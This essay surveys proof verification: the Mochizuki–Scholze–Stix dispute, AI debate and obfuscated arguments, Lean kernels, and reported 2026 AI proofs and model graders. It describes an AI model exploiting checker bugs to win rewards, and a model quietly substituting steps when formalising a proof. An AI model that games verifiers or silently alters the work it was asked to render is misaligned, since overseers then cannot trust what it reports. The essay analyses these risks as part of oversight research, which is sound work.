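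Project LANA gives a small example of why such distinctions can matter. It compares the ordinary integers with the polynomials whose coefficients are 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic done modulo 3. If you leave out zero, you can match their members so that multiplication works identically in both systems. Addition does not match, because 1 + 1 is a prime in the integers but equals −1, which is not a prime, in the polynomials. Anyone who treated the systems as the same would soon make mistakes. The group warns that the example lacks important features of IUT, so it shows only that Mochizuki's type of reply is reasonable and gives no evidence that his proof works.

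### Why finding the step did not end the dispute

Mochizuki, Scholze and Stix agree that the argument depends on Corollary 3.12, but they disagree about what the step consists of. Scholze and Stix think that their simplified version keeps everything relevant, and that because it fails, the proof does too. Mochizuki thinks that they refuted a different argument. To break the step down further, the two sides would need a list of sub-claims that both accept as an expansion of it, and they have never had one.

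Such a list was hard to draw up from the papers. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by brief proofs saying that the result follows from the definitions. Project LANA found a similar difficulty with one of the properties that Mochizuki uses to justify the corollary. He describes an input and an output as "linked" by isomorphisms, which are matches that preserve structure. But any two objects of this kind are isomorphic, so saying that a match exists adds no information. The link needs a more precise definition before anyone can check it.

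The two sides did talk. Mochizuki hosted the discussions in 2018, and in December 2022 he wrote to Stix, copying Scholze and Gerd Faltings, to invite them to reopen the dialogue (*Invitation to reopen dialogue concerning IUT*). But he had stayed away from the 2015 and 2016 workshops where other mathematicians tried to understand the papers, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020).

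The two sides also could not find a judge whom both would accept. A journal normally fills that role, and the *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, but Mochizuki was its editor-in-chief. The other editors said that he had taken no part in the decision. In *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*, Fesenko defends the choice of journal by pointing to the distinguished mathematicians who handled the papers and saying that 90% of the world's experts in anabelian geometry, the field IUT draws on, work in Japan. This is a fair reason to submit the papers there, but it did not persuade the critics. *Latest on abc* reports that Scholze told *Nature* his judgement had not changed in any way.

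Supporters of Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory often say that its critics have not studied it enough. This is probably true of many people with an opinion about it, but not all. *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, from the Reciprocity Project, is by a writer who visited Mochizuki several times, attended conferences on the theory, and eventually came to agree with the basic criticisms of Scholze and Stix.

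Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, disagrees with both sides. Mochizuki's argument averages over many versions of a certain arithmetic structure, and Joshi says Mochizuki never adequately showed that more than one version exists. He credits Scholze and Stix with noticing this, but argues they were wrong to conclude that many versions cannot exist. Joshi's attempt to repair the theory also has critics.

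### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Most experts still regard the abc conjecture as unproved, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*. The most substantial recent progress has been in stating what the two sides disagree about. Project LANA began preparing in 2023 and went public in March 2026. Its five core members include Hoshi, who took Mochizuki's side in the 2018 discussions, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led an earlier project to check a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean.

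In its interim report of July 2026, the group reduced the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 to one equation, which compares two ways of constructing a match between the same two number lines. One starts from the original object in its own setting. The other starts from the weakened information, rebuilds the missing structure and depends on a choice called S. The proof needs at least one S for which both constructions give the same match. The group believes that Corollary 3.12 and the abc conjecture would follow from this, but it has not proved it and describes the equation as "not manifestly false".

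Project LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that the routes in their diagram conflict, that repairing the conflict would ruin the inequality, and that the problem involves identifying copies of the number line. It does not endorse their view that small changes cannot save the proof. It agrees with Mochizuki that his intended argument does not pass through Scholze and Stix's diagram, because the final comparison takes place on one side of the link. Many of its members think the original paper lacks a proof that anyone could formalise, but the group could not agree on this.

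Work on a formal version has started but has not settled the question. Mochizuki (2025) called Lean-style formalisation of IUT an important goal and reported progress towards it. After a meeting in San Diego in February 2026, Topaz wrote a Lean skeleton of the logic leading up to the disputed point, and Mochizuki's group wrote rough code intended to fill the gap. Much of that code is still black boxes, so it is not a complete formal proof. The summary of the interim report in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) says that the project's members still cannot tell whether the gap is real or comes from their own incomplete understanding.

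The critics have the stronger position for now, even if their diagram misdescribes Mochizuki's strategy, because an author has to supply a step when competent readers ask for it. Fourteen years after the papers appeared, a group that includes one of his close colleagues cannot write this step down. That failure does not show that the step is false. Both sides can now argue about a specific equation, which is more definite than what they had in 2018, and a proof of it would quickly weaken the critics' case.

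### Using debate to judge AI

A person may be unable to check an AI model's answer because the work behind it is too long or too difficult. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue about the answer in front of a human judge. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each can gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

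The mathematical case for debate is easiest to see in a board game. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win within 100 moves. A judge working alone might have to consider every reply to every move, which is too many to check. In a debate, the model that answers "yes" plays first and the model that answers "no" plays second. They play one game, and the judge looks only at the final position. If the first player can force a win and both models play perfectly, "yes" wins.

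Irving and colleagues used this idea to show that, with perfect play, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who reads a single written argument with no opponent can settle only the questions in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is smaller. The result assumes that the judge can assess the end of the debate correctly. It also assumes perfect play, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out would require debaters with unlimited computing power. No real model can always play perfectly, so the theorem does not show that an honest one would win.

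In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) try to remove the need for unlimited computing power. They want the honest model to do not much more work than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements to stay fixed however long the solution is. In their example of a legal contract, a person would look at a small, fixed number of sentences whatever the contract's length.

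In the simplest version, one model writes out the whole solution and an opponent flags a step as wrong. The opponent can find a mistake by redoing the work and comparing the results line by line. A person then only has to judge the flagged step. The honest model can win even against an opponent with far more computing power, because extra power cannot make a correct step wrong.

Human judgement is less consistent than this, so the researchers also covered cases where the same question may get different answers. This version requires that small changes in how likely people are to give each answer do not greatly affect the final result. The researchers checked its main theorem in Lean 4, which supports the mathematics but does not show that any particular task satisfies the assumptions.

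The most demanding assumption is that the honest model can write out its entire solution in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible even when the model's own reasoning is short. A single step for the model may expand into an enormous number of steps for a human. Expanding only the disputed part, as in the descent described earlier, could avoid writing out the whole solution, but the critic would have to know which part to dispute.

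### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments with human debaters and judges in which some dishonest tactics had a remedy. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning after hearing the opponent's reply, and cross-examination could prevent this by making the debater commit to a meaning. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong without either knowing which step was responsible.

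Suppose a dishonest model claims that 2,021 is prime because no whole number from 2 to 44 divides it. It splits this into four sub-claims: that there is no divisor from 2 to 11, from 12 to 22, from 23 to 33, or from 34 to 44. The last is false because 2,021 = 43 × 47, which anyone can find by trying the numbers in turn. But if the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes, no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The Miller–Rabin test can still quickly show that the number is composite, so the honest model can show that one of the ranges must contain a divisor, but it cannot identify which.

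If the dishonest model splits its claim into ten ranges each time, an honest model that has to guess has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the false sub-claim in each round. The repeated splitting that made the descent so efficient therefore reduces its chance of still being on the right path after six rounds to one in a million. The judge cannot solve this by rejecting every long argument that nobody has checked in full, because that would also reject correct ones.

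In the prime number example, the honest model can also win by showing the judge the Miller–Rabin calculation, which proves that the number is composite without finding a divisor. Other questions may have no such shortcut. The mathematicians who doubted Mochizuki's proof between 2012 and 2018 were in a somewhat similar position, since they had reasons for suspicion but could not name a faulty step. However, nobody had shown that his conclusion was false, and most of his doubters did not claim that it was.

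*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the three researchers who developed doubly-efficient debate, changes the critic's task. One model, the prover, still splits the claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, now gives each sub-claim a probability of being true instead of having to pick out a false one. The prover then chooses a probability to dispute and marks it as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

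In the example of the 600-digit number, where the possible divisors are split into ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim of "no divisor here" a 90% chance of being true, which fits with one of the ten being false. To beat those estimates, the prover would have to identify the range that contains the divisor, which it can't do either. A prover that cannot find its own hidden error therefore gains no advantage from the estimator's inability to find it. In the theory, the estimator succeeds if no feasible calculation can distinguish its probabilities from the truth. Under certain assumptions, an honest model can then win with about as much computing effort as its opponent.

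One of those assumptions is stability, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities must not greatly change the conclusion. Long chains of deduction can easily fail this condition because small doubts about each step compound. An estimator that gives each of 1,000 correct steps a 99.9% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, gives the whole proof only a 37% chance. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that tolerates slight uncertainty about its steps, and it may have the right answer without such an argument. Barnes and Christiano's problem remains open for those cases.

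*How to Avoid Debate* removes the opponent, so a single model has to prove its answer to a judge who can consult human judgements. The aim is again to keep the work manageable for both. Without a second model to find the flaw, the judge's own questions have to be good enough to expose a false answer.

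## What does a computer-checked proof settle, and what does it leave to people?

In mathematics, a computer program can check an argument in place of a judge if someone writes the whole argument in a formal language. The program checks every step, so a critic does not have to guess where a mistake is. If the program accepts the proof and has no bug that affects the result, the conclusion follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended, whether to accept the axioms and trust the program, and whether they understand the argument.

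### How a proof assistant works

Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013, and no other proof assistant is now as widely used, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
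  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` on the third line is the formal statement. In English, it means that if m and n are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), m is twice some number a, and n is twice some number b, then m + n is twice some number c. The rest is a set of instructions for building the proof. The two `obtain` lines name the numbers a and b, and the last line gives a + b as the value of c. The `omega` command then searches for a proof that m + n = 2(a + b).

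Lean turns these instructions into a proof term, a longer and fully explicit version of the argument. This relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and programming, which treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. The proof term here is a function that takes m, n and proofs that both are even, and returns a number c with a proof that m + n = 2c.

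The kernel, a small program inside Lean, applies fixed rules to work out what each piece of the term proves. It rejects the term if the pieces do not fit together or the result differs from the formal statement. If the author had written a + b + 1 on the last line, `omega` would have found no proof and Lean would have reported an error. Even a bug in `omega` should not let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever `omega` produces. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, not the much larger set of tools that help them write proofs.

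In Lean, authors can write `sorry` in place of a proof or add their own axioms. Lean tracks both, so anyone can list what a theorem assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, one of which is a version of the axiom of choice.

### A proof that referees could not certify

Thomas Hales turned to computer checking because human referees could not certify the whole of his proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998, and it combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure that it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

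The referees could not check everything, but they had not named a faulty step that Hales could expand or repair. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to have a computer check the proof instead, and his team finished in August 2014. They used two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The project took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts, according to Hales's own figures in The Indian Express.

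Authors can have the same difficulty with their own work. Peter Scholze told Quanta Magazine (2021) that one of his proofs had so many parts that he was not certain it was right. A year after writing it down, he asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London whether it could be formalized in Lean. His question started the project that Commelin and Topaz led, and the check succeeded.

For years, most mathematicians didn't formalise their proofs because it took too much work. AI models have now greatly reduced that work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean, by following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. Buzzard had planned to spend five years on the same task, and in April he had laughed when people asked him whether AI would help, de Moura recalled in an interview for Superinteressante's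 *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, the conjecture implies a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed.

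On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he began serious work on it on 6 October and made the crucial breakthrough on 15 November. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 20 months to read the code.

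Alpöge has acknowledged that the proof uses methods outside his field that he does not fully understand. In his note, quoted by Mint (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also gave a figure of more than 250,000 pages, which news outlets repeated. Business Standard reports that he later said this was a joke and that he had not expected anyone to take it literally. He left out a conventional paper because he did not want a poor AI-written account attached to this problem. He conceded that the Lean code was also "full of garbage", although it compiled.

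Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean: whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, announced that Alpöge's proof had passed all four checks. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprinted.

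### Checking that it is the right theorem

A formal statement can look right but mean something else. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because the answer must also be a natural number. Someone who uses natural numbers where they meant integers can therefore prove that a − b is never negative. The proof is valid, so the kernel accepts it, but the kernel cannot check whether the statement matches what the author meant.

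Alpöge avoided most of this risk by proving a statement that other people had already written. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is very short:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 only for a technical reason. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib gives it a stand-in value.

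The short statement depends on a longer definition of `riemannZeta`, which people also have to check. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they built the theory of this function and its relatives in Mathlib. They used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on contains infinitely many primes if its first term and its step have no common factor. A wrong definition would probably have hindered this work. Their paper also appeared more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit that proof.

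The verifiers still had to check that Alpöge's code proved this statement and not a similar one. They put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was identical to his theorem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the code could not have assumed the hypothesis. He also tested whether the result could be used to prove statements equivalent to the hypothesis.

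Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file, a list of bare proof terms. Checking this file is safer than checking the original code, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and the export cannot. Several checkers then examined the proof. The table combines the results reported by Head Topics and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

| Checker | What it had accepted by 22 November |
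|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | All 175,187 modules; Sutherland's run on the full export was unfinished |
| nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust | The full export, in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | The full export, in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

The joint statement had already included the official kernel among the programs that accepted the export, so the unfinished run was repeating that check.

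The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function, but it does not cover every kind of L-function.

General acceptance of the proof will take time. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and broad acceptance among mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft that explains some of the proof's methods. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If Masullo's proof holds up, the theorem will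 have a proof that people can read.

### Can people trust the checker?

A very long proof needs an extremely reliable checker. If each of 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected mistake, the chance that the whole proof was right would be only about one in 24 million. A kernel can do better because it doesn't make random slips. It applies the same rules every time, so its reliability depends on whether those rules are correct and coded without bugs.

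Lean's kernel has had such bugs. One allowed specially written code to make the kernel accept any theorem, and it led to a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody had proved it, and the bug gave no evidence either way.

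Ramana Kumar discovered the bug and Kiran Gopinathan reported it. The developers fixed it on 28 July in the release described in the Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Comparing the theorem with a trusted copy of its statement would not have caught the problem, because the statement could be correct even though the proof was invalid. The nanoda checker did not have this bug, but it had a different one, since fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

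His demonstration weakens the usual case for using several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This protects well against honest mistakes, which are very unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs in the same proof, but less well against someone looking for bugs. An AI model might look for them too, if its developers reward it whenever a checker accepts its work. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AIs with a goal will "cheat like crazy" to achieve it.

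Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, offer stronger protection because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. People still have to trust the computers that run these checkers, but a bug like the one in July would now have to get past a program whose rules have been proved sound. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong with the Riemann proof at approximately zero. That seems fair for the checking, and because the formal statement is short and well tested, there is little room for doubt that it expresses the hypothesis correctly.

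### When the code and the paper are different proofs

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the solution to the equations breaks down after a finite time. OpenAI's model produced a 166-page paper and a Lean proof that blow-up is possible. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*.

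The official Navier-Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves it. OpenAI's result covers the two in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) notes that this is enough for the prize but does not settle every case. Mathematicians have debated whether the result answers the original question. Lean can check that the theorem is true, but it cannot settle their disagreement about which theorem matters.

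A more surprising difficulty emerged on 6 October, when Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments. They first illustrated how this can happen with a school-level example, in which a student has to prove that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The student claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are at least zero. This is wrong, since at x = 0 the factorised version gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct version is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

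The researchers gave the student's faulty proof to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but the student's argument was still wrong. A model translating a proof this way will typically revise its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks the code against the statement, not against the original argument, so the model can replace a bad step, or even a good one, without anyone noticing.

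Bastounis and colleagues found similar changes in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function (measures of how quickly it changes) using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound on a term involving the fluid's pressure, by a different method. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

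The theorem is therefore still proved, because the rest of the Lean proof works with the weaker lemma. But the Lean code doesn't prove the paper's stronger lemma, so a mathematician who wants to use that lemma has to check the written argument in the ordinary way. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing only code, but that left mathematicians with no written argument to read.

Finding the differences is slow. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking. Translating the Lean code back into English would not avoid this work, because someone would have to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will ever stop. No computer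 can solve that problem in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but people can still compare one particular paper with its code, as the three researchers did.

### OpenAI's October results

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two depended on. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI has also amended several others because of mistakes that invalidated their results.

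A kernel would reject a sign error in a formal proof, but it can only check what someone has formalised. By OpenAI's count, 300 of the 719 remaining main results (about 42%) have a Lean proof. Mathematicians have to check the other 419 by reading them, which may not be easy. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

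The 300 formal proofs also leave work for people. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had agreed on the formal statement well before anyone had a proof. Many research results have no such statement in Mathlib, so whoever formalises the proof has to write the statement too, often with new definitions. Someone who knows the subject then has to check the statement and any new definitions.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published the model's output for two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Solving the Clay Institute's problem requires proving that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", which roughly means that its lightest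 particle cannot have a mass arbitrarily close to zero. OpenAI says its model has proved the first part.

OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. They have said they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. This is cautious, but nobody else can check the proof or even see exactly what it claims. The precise claim matters because people could reasonably disagree about what it takes for a physical theory to exist mathematically. A formal proof that anyone could run would let outsiders check the reasoning without relying on the physicists, though they would still need to study the statement it proves carefully.

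### Is it enough to judge the statement?

In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), Stanford computer scientist Brando Miranda argues that people should stop grading proofs and concentrate on statements. The paper responds to QEDBench, a project in which people with PhD-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading written proofs to measure how well AI models grade them. The models were too lenient, and authoritative-looking formatting swayed them more than correctness did. Miranda praised the project's care but thought it measured the wrong thing.

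He argues that people want AI graders because nobody can check a very long argument line by line. Once the argument is formal, the kernel can check it without relying on another model to grade it. The difficult part is translating the theorem into a faithful formal statement. No program can confirm that the translation matches what someone meant, so he leaves only that comparison to a judge.

Having a computer check the proof saves people a great deal of work. Miranda's earlier post, *Asking the Right Question* (2026), uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line but has a proof beyond most mathematicians. He also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all, presumably because people will trust it. He accepts that people have to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and that AI agents mostly still fail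 to write formal theorems that cover everything they should.

Tao's experience supports part of this view. He told Live Science that bad writing used to reveal poor mathematicians, and that AI has "broken that signal". According to de Moura, when strangers write to Tao with a proof of a famous conjecture, he now tells them to check it in Lean first. But in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the territory around them, and said that people can learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final answer.

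Other mathematicians have made the same complaint about particular proofs. James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, though mathematicians believed it was correct. Buzzard, a prominent advocate of Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI labs were doing only one part of the job. Lean can certify that 17 + 18 = 35, but no journal would publish that result. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University points out that journals consider whether a paper is interesting as well as whether it is correct.

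Miranda is right about correctness, at least where a faithful formal statement is available. Hundreds of papers and books have explored what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. If Alpöge's proof is sound, their authors can now drop that assumption without reading his code. His critics care about what mathematicians get from a proof beyond the theorem. Tao said in March that people prize the hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant fields. Mathematicians can't find either from a kernel's check alone. Alpöge thinks much of his code may be unnecessary, and anyone who wants to extend his method to other L-functions will first have to work out which of the 17 million lines contain the idea.

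## How does a verifiable domain differ from a model that can verify?

Whether a domain is verifiable depends on the field and the people trained in it, while the ability to verify work varies between models and may change with the next release. Mathematicians could check one another's proofs long before language models existed, and mathematics is no less verifiable when a model accepts bad proofs.

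The difference shows when two models mark the same work. For *Hard2Verify*, experts marked the steps of 200 olympiad-level solutions, and Pandit and colleagues then gave those solutions to 29 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the experts on about 90% of the solutions, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly every step, right or wrong.

| | The model checks the work well | The model checks the work badly |
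|---|---|---|
| Practitioners agree about the steps | GPT-5 marking olympiad solutions | Llama 3.3 70B marking the same solutions |
| Practitioners do not agree about the steps | A model that can tell a good pricing plan from a bad one | A model that approves any pricing plan that sounds confident |

The examples in the top row are real, but those in the bottom row are imaginary because it is hard to show that a model belongs in either bottom cell. Experts could give trusted verdicts on the olympiad solutions, but nobody can for the pricing plans. If two trained directors disagree about whether a rival will match a price cut, a model that sides with either agrees with one expert and contradicts another. A developer could test both imaginary models against the directors' judgments and give them the same score.

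Results can sometimes take the place of agreement. After several hundred elections, a good forecaster's record will look different from a bad one's. But such a record requires many comparable cases, which a company setting its prices seldom has.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

A grader's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct work it rejects.

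Suppose a grader receives 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are correct. It accepts 90% of the correct proofs (180) and 40% of the wrong ones (320), so only 36% of the 500 proofs it accepts are correct. If it accepted just 1% of the wrong proofs (8), 96% of the 188 proofs it accepted would be correct.

Reducing the number of correct proofs the first grader rejects would help much less. If it never rejected a correct proof but still accepted 40% of the wrong ones, only 38% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. Wrong proofs outnumber correct ones four to one here, so the false acceptance rate matters far more to anyone who relies on the accepted proofs.

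The first grader's overall accuracy is 66%, because it gives the right verdict on 180 correct proofs and 480 wrong ones. A program that rejected every proof would score 80% but be useless. Accuracy also depends on the share of proofs that are correct. If that share were 80% instead of 20%, the same grader would score 84% without being any better at checking.

The next table shows how much the results depend on the share of submitted proofs that are correct. The grader accepts 90% of the correct proofs in every case.

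| Share of submitted proofs that are correct | Accepted proofs that are correct, if the grader accepts 40% of wrong ones | If it accepts 10% | If it accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 36% | 69% | 96% |
| 2% | 4% | 16% | 65% |

The bottom row most closely resembles research on open problems, where most attempts fail. A grader that works well on homework can be nearly useless there, even if its error rates stay the same.

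Researchers who test graders usually report scores that do not depend on the mix of correct and wrong work in the test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct work that the grader accepts and the share of wrong work that it rejects. If these shares are a and b, balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low whenever either share is low. A grader that accepts everything gets a balanced accuracy of 50% but a balanced F1 of 0%.

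Even graders with the same balanced F1 can differ in how often the proofs they accept are correct. The first grader above accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects 60% of wrong ones, which gives it a balanced F1 of 72. A stricter grader that accepts 60% of correct proofs and rejects 90% of wrong ones also gets 72. But in the pile of 1,000, 36% of the proofs the first grader accepts are correct, and 60% of those the stricter grader accepts are. Anyone choosing a grader therefore needs to know both how often it accepts correct proofs and how often it rejects wrong ones.

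### How well models check written proofs

Pandit and colleagues published their results in October 2025, more than a year ago. GPT-5 scored highest, with a balanced F1 of 85.8 on single steps and 89.5 on whole solutions. It scored lower, at 69.7, when asked to name the first wrong step. A grader can correctly reject a solution but object to the wrong line, which is little help to an author who wants to repair the solution. GPT-5 improved to 75.7 when it marked every step and the researchers took the first one it had marked wrong.

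Weaker models failed mainly by accepting wrong steps. Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 54.3 on single steps and a balanced F1 of 18.4. These scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. A better model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, made the same kind of mistake in one of the cases the researchers examined. A solution proved an equation for a single input and then claimed that it held in general. The human markers noticed the gap, but the model accepted the step without mentioning it.

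Results were similar in university mathematics. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 problems. Forty-eight experts marked the proofs, two per problem where possible, with a third to settle disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed minor gaps in the explanation.

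The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that figure, passing 72.2%, but this made it look more accurate than it was, because most of its mistakes cancelled out in the total. Out of every 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 would fail about 83 of the 677 sound proofs (12.3%) and pass about 128 of the 323 flawed ones (39.6%).

GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues considered the strongest grader, still accepted 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. Formatting explains a little of this. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max favoured proofs with more typeset mathematics, but the correlations were weak (about 0.16 and 0.17), and GPT-5.2 Pro did not favour such proofs.

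In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, several of the model graders gave much higher marks than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were harsher than the experts, who accepted proofs that left out routine steps a specialist could fill in. Models and mathematicians can therefore apply different standards for how much an author has to write down, as mathematicians do among themselves.

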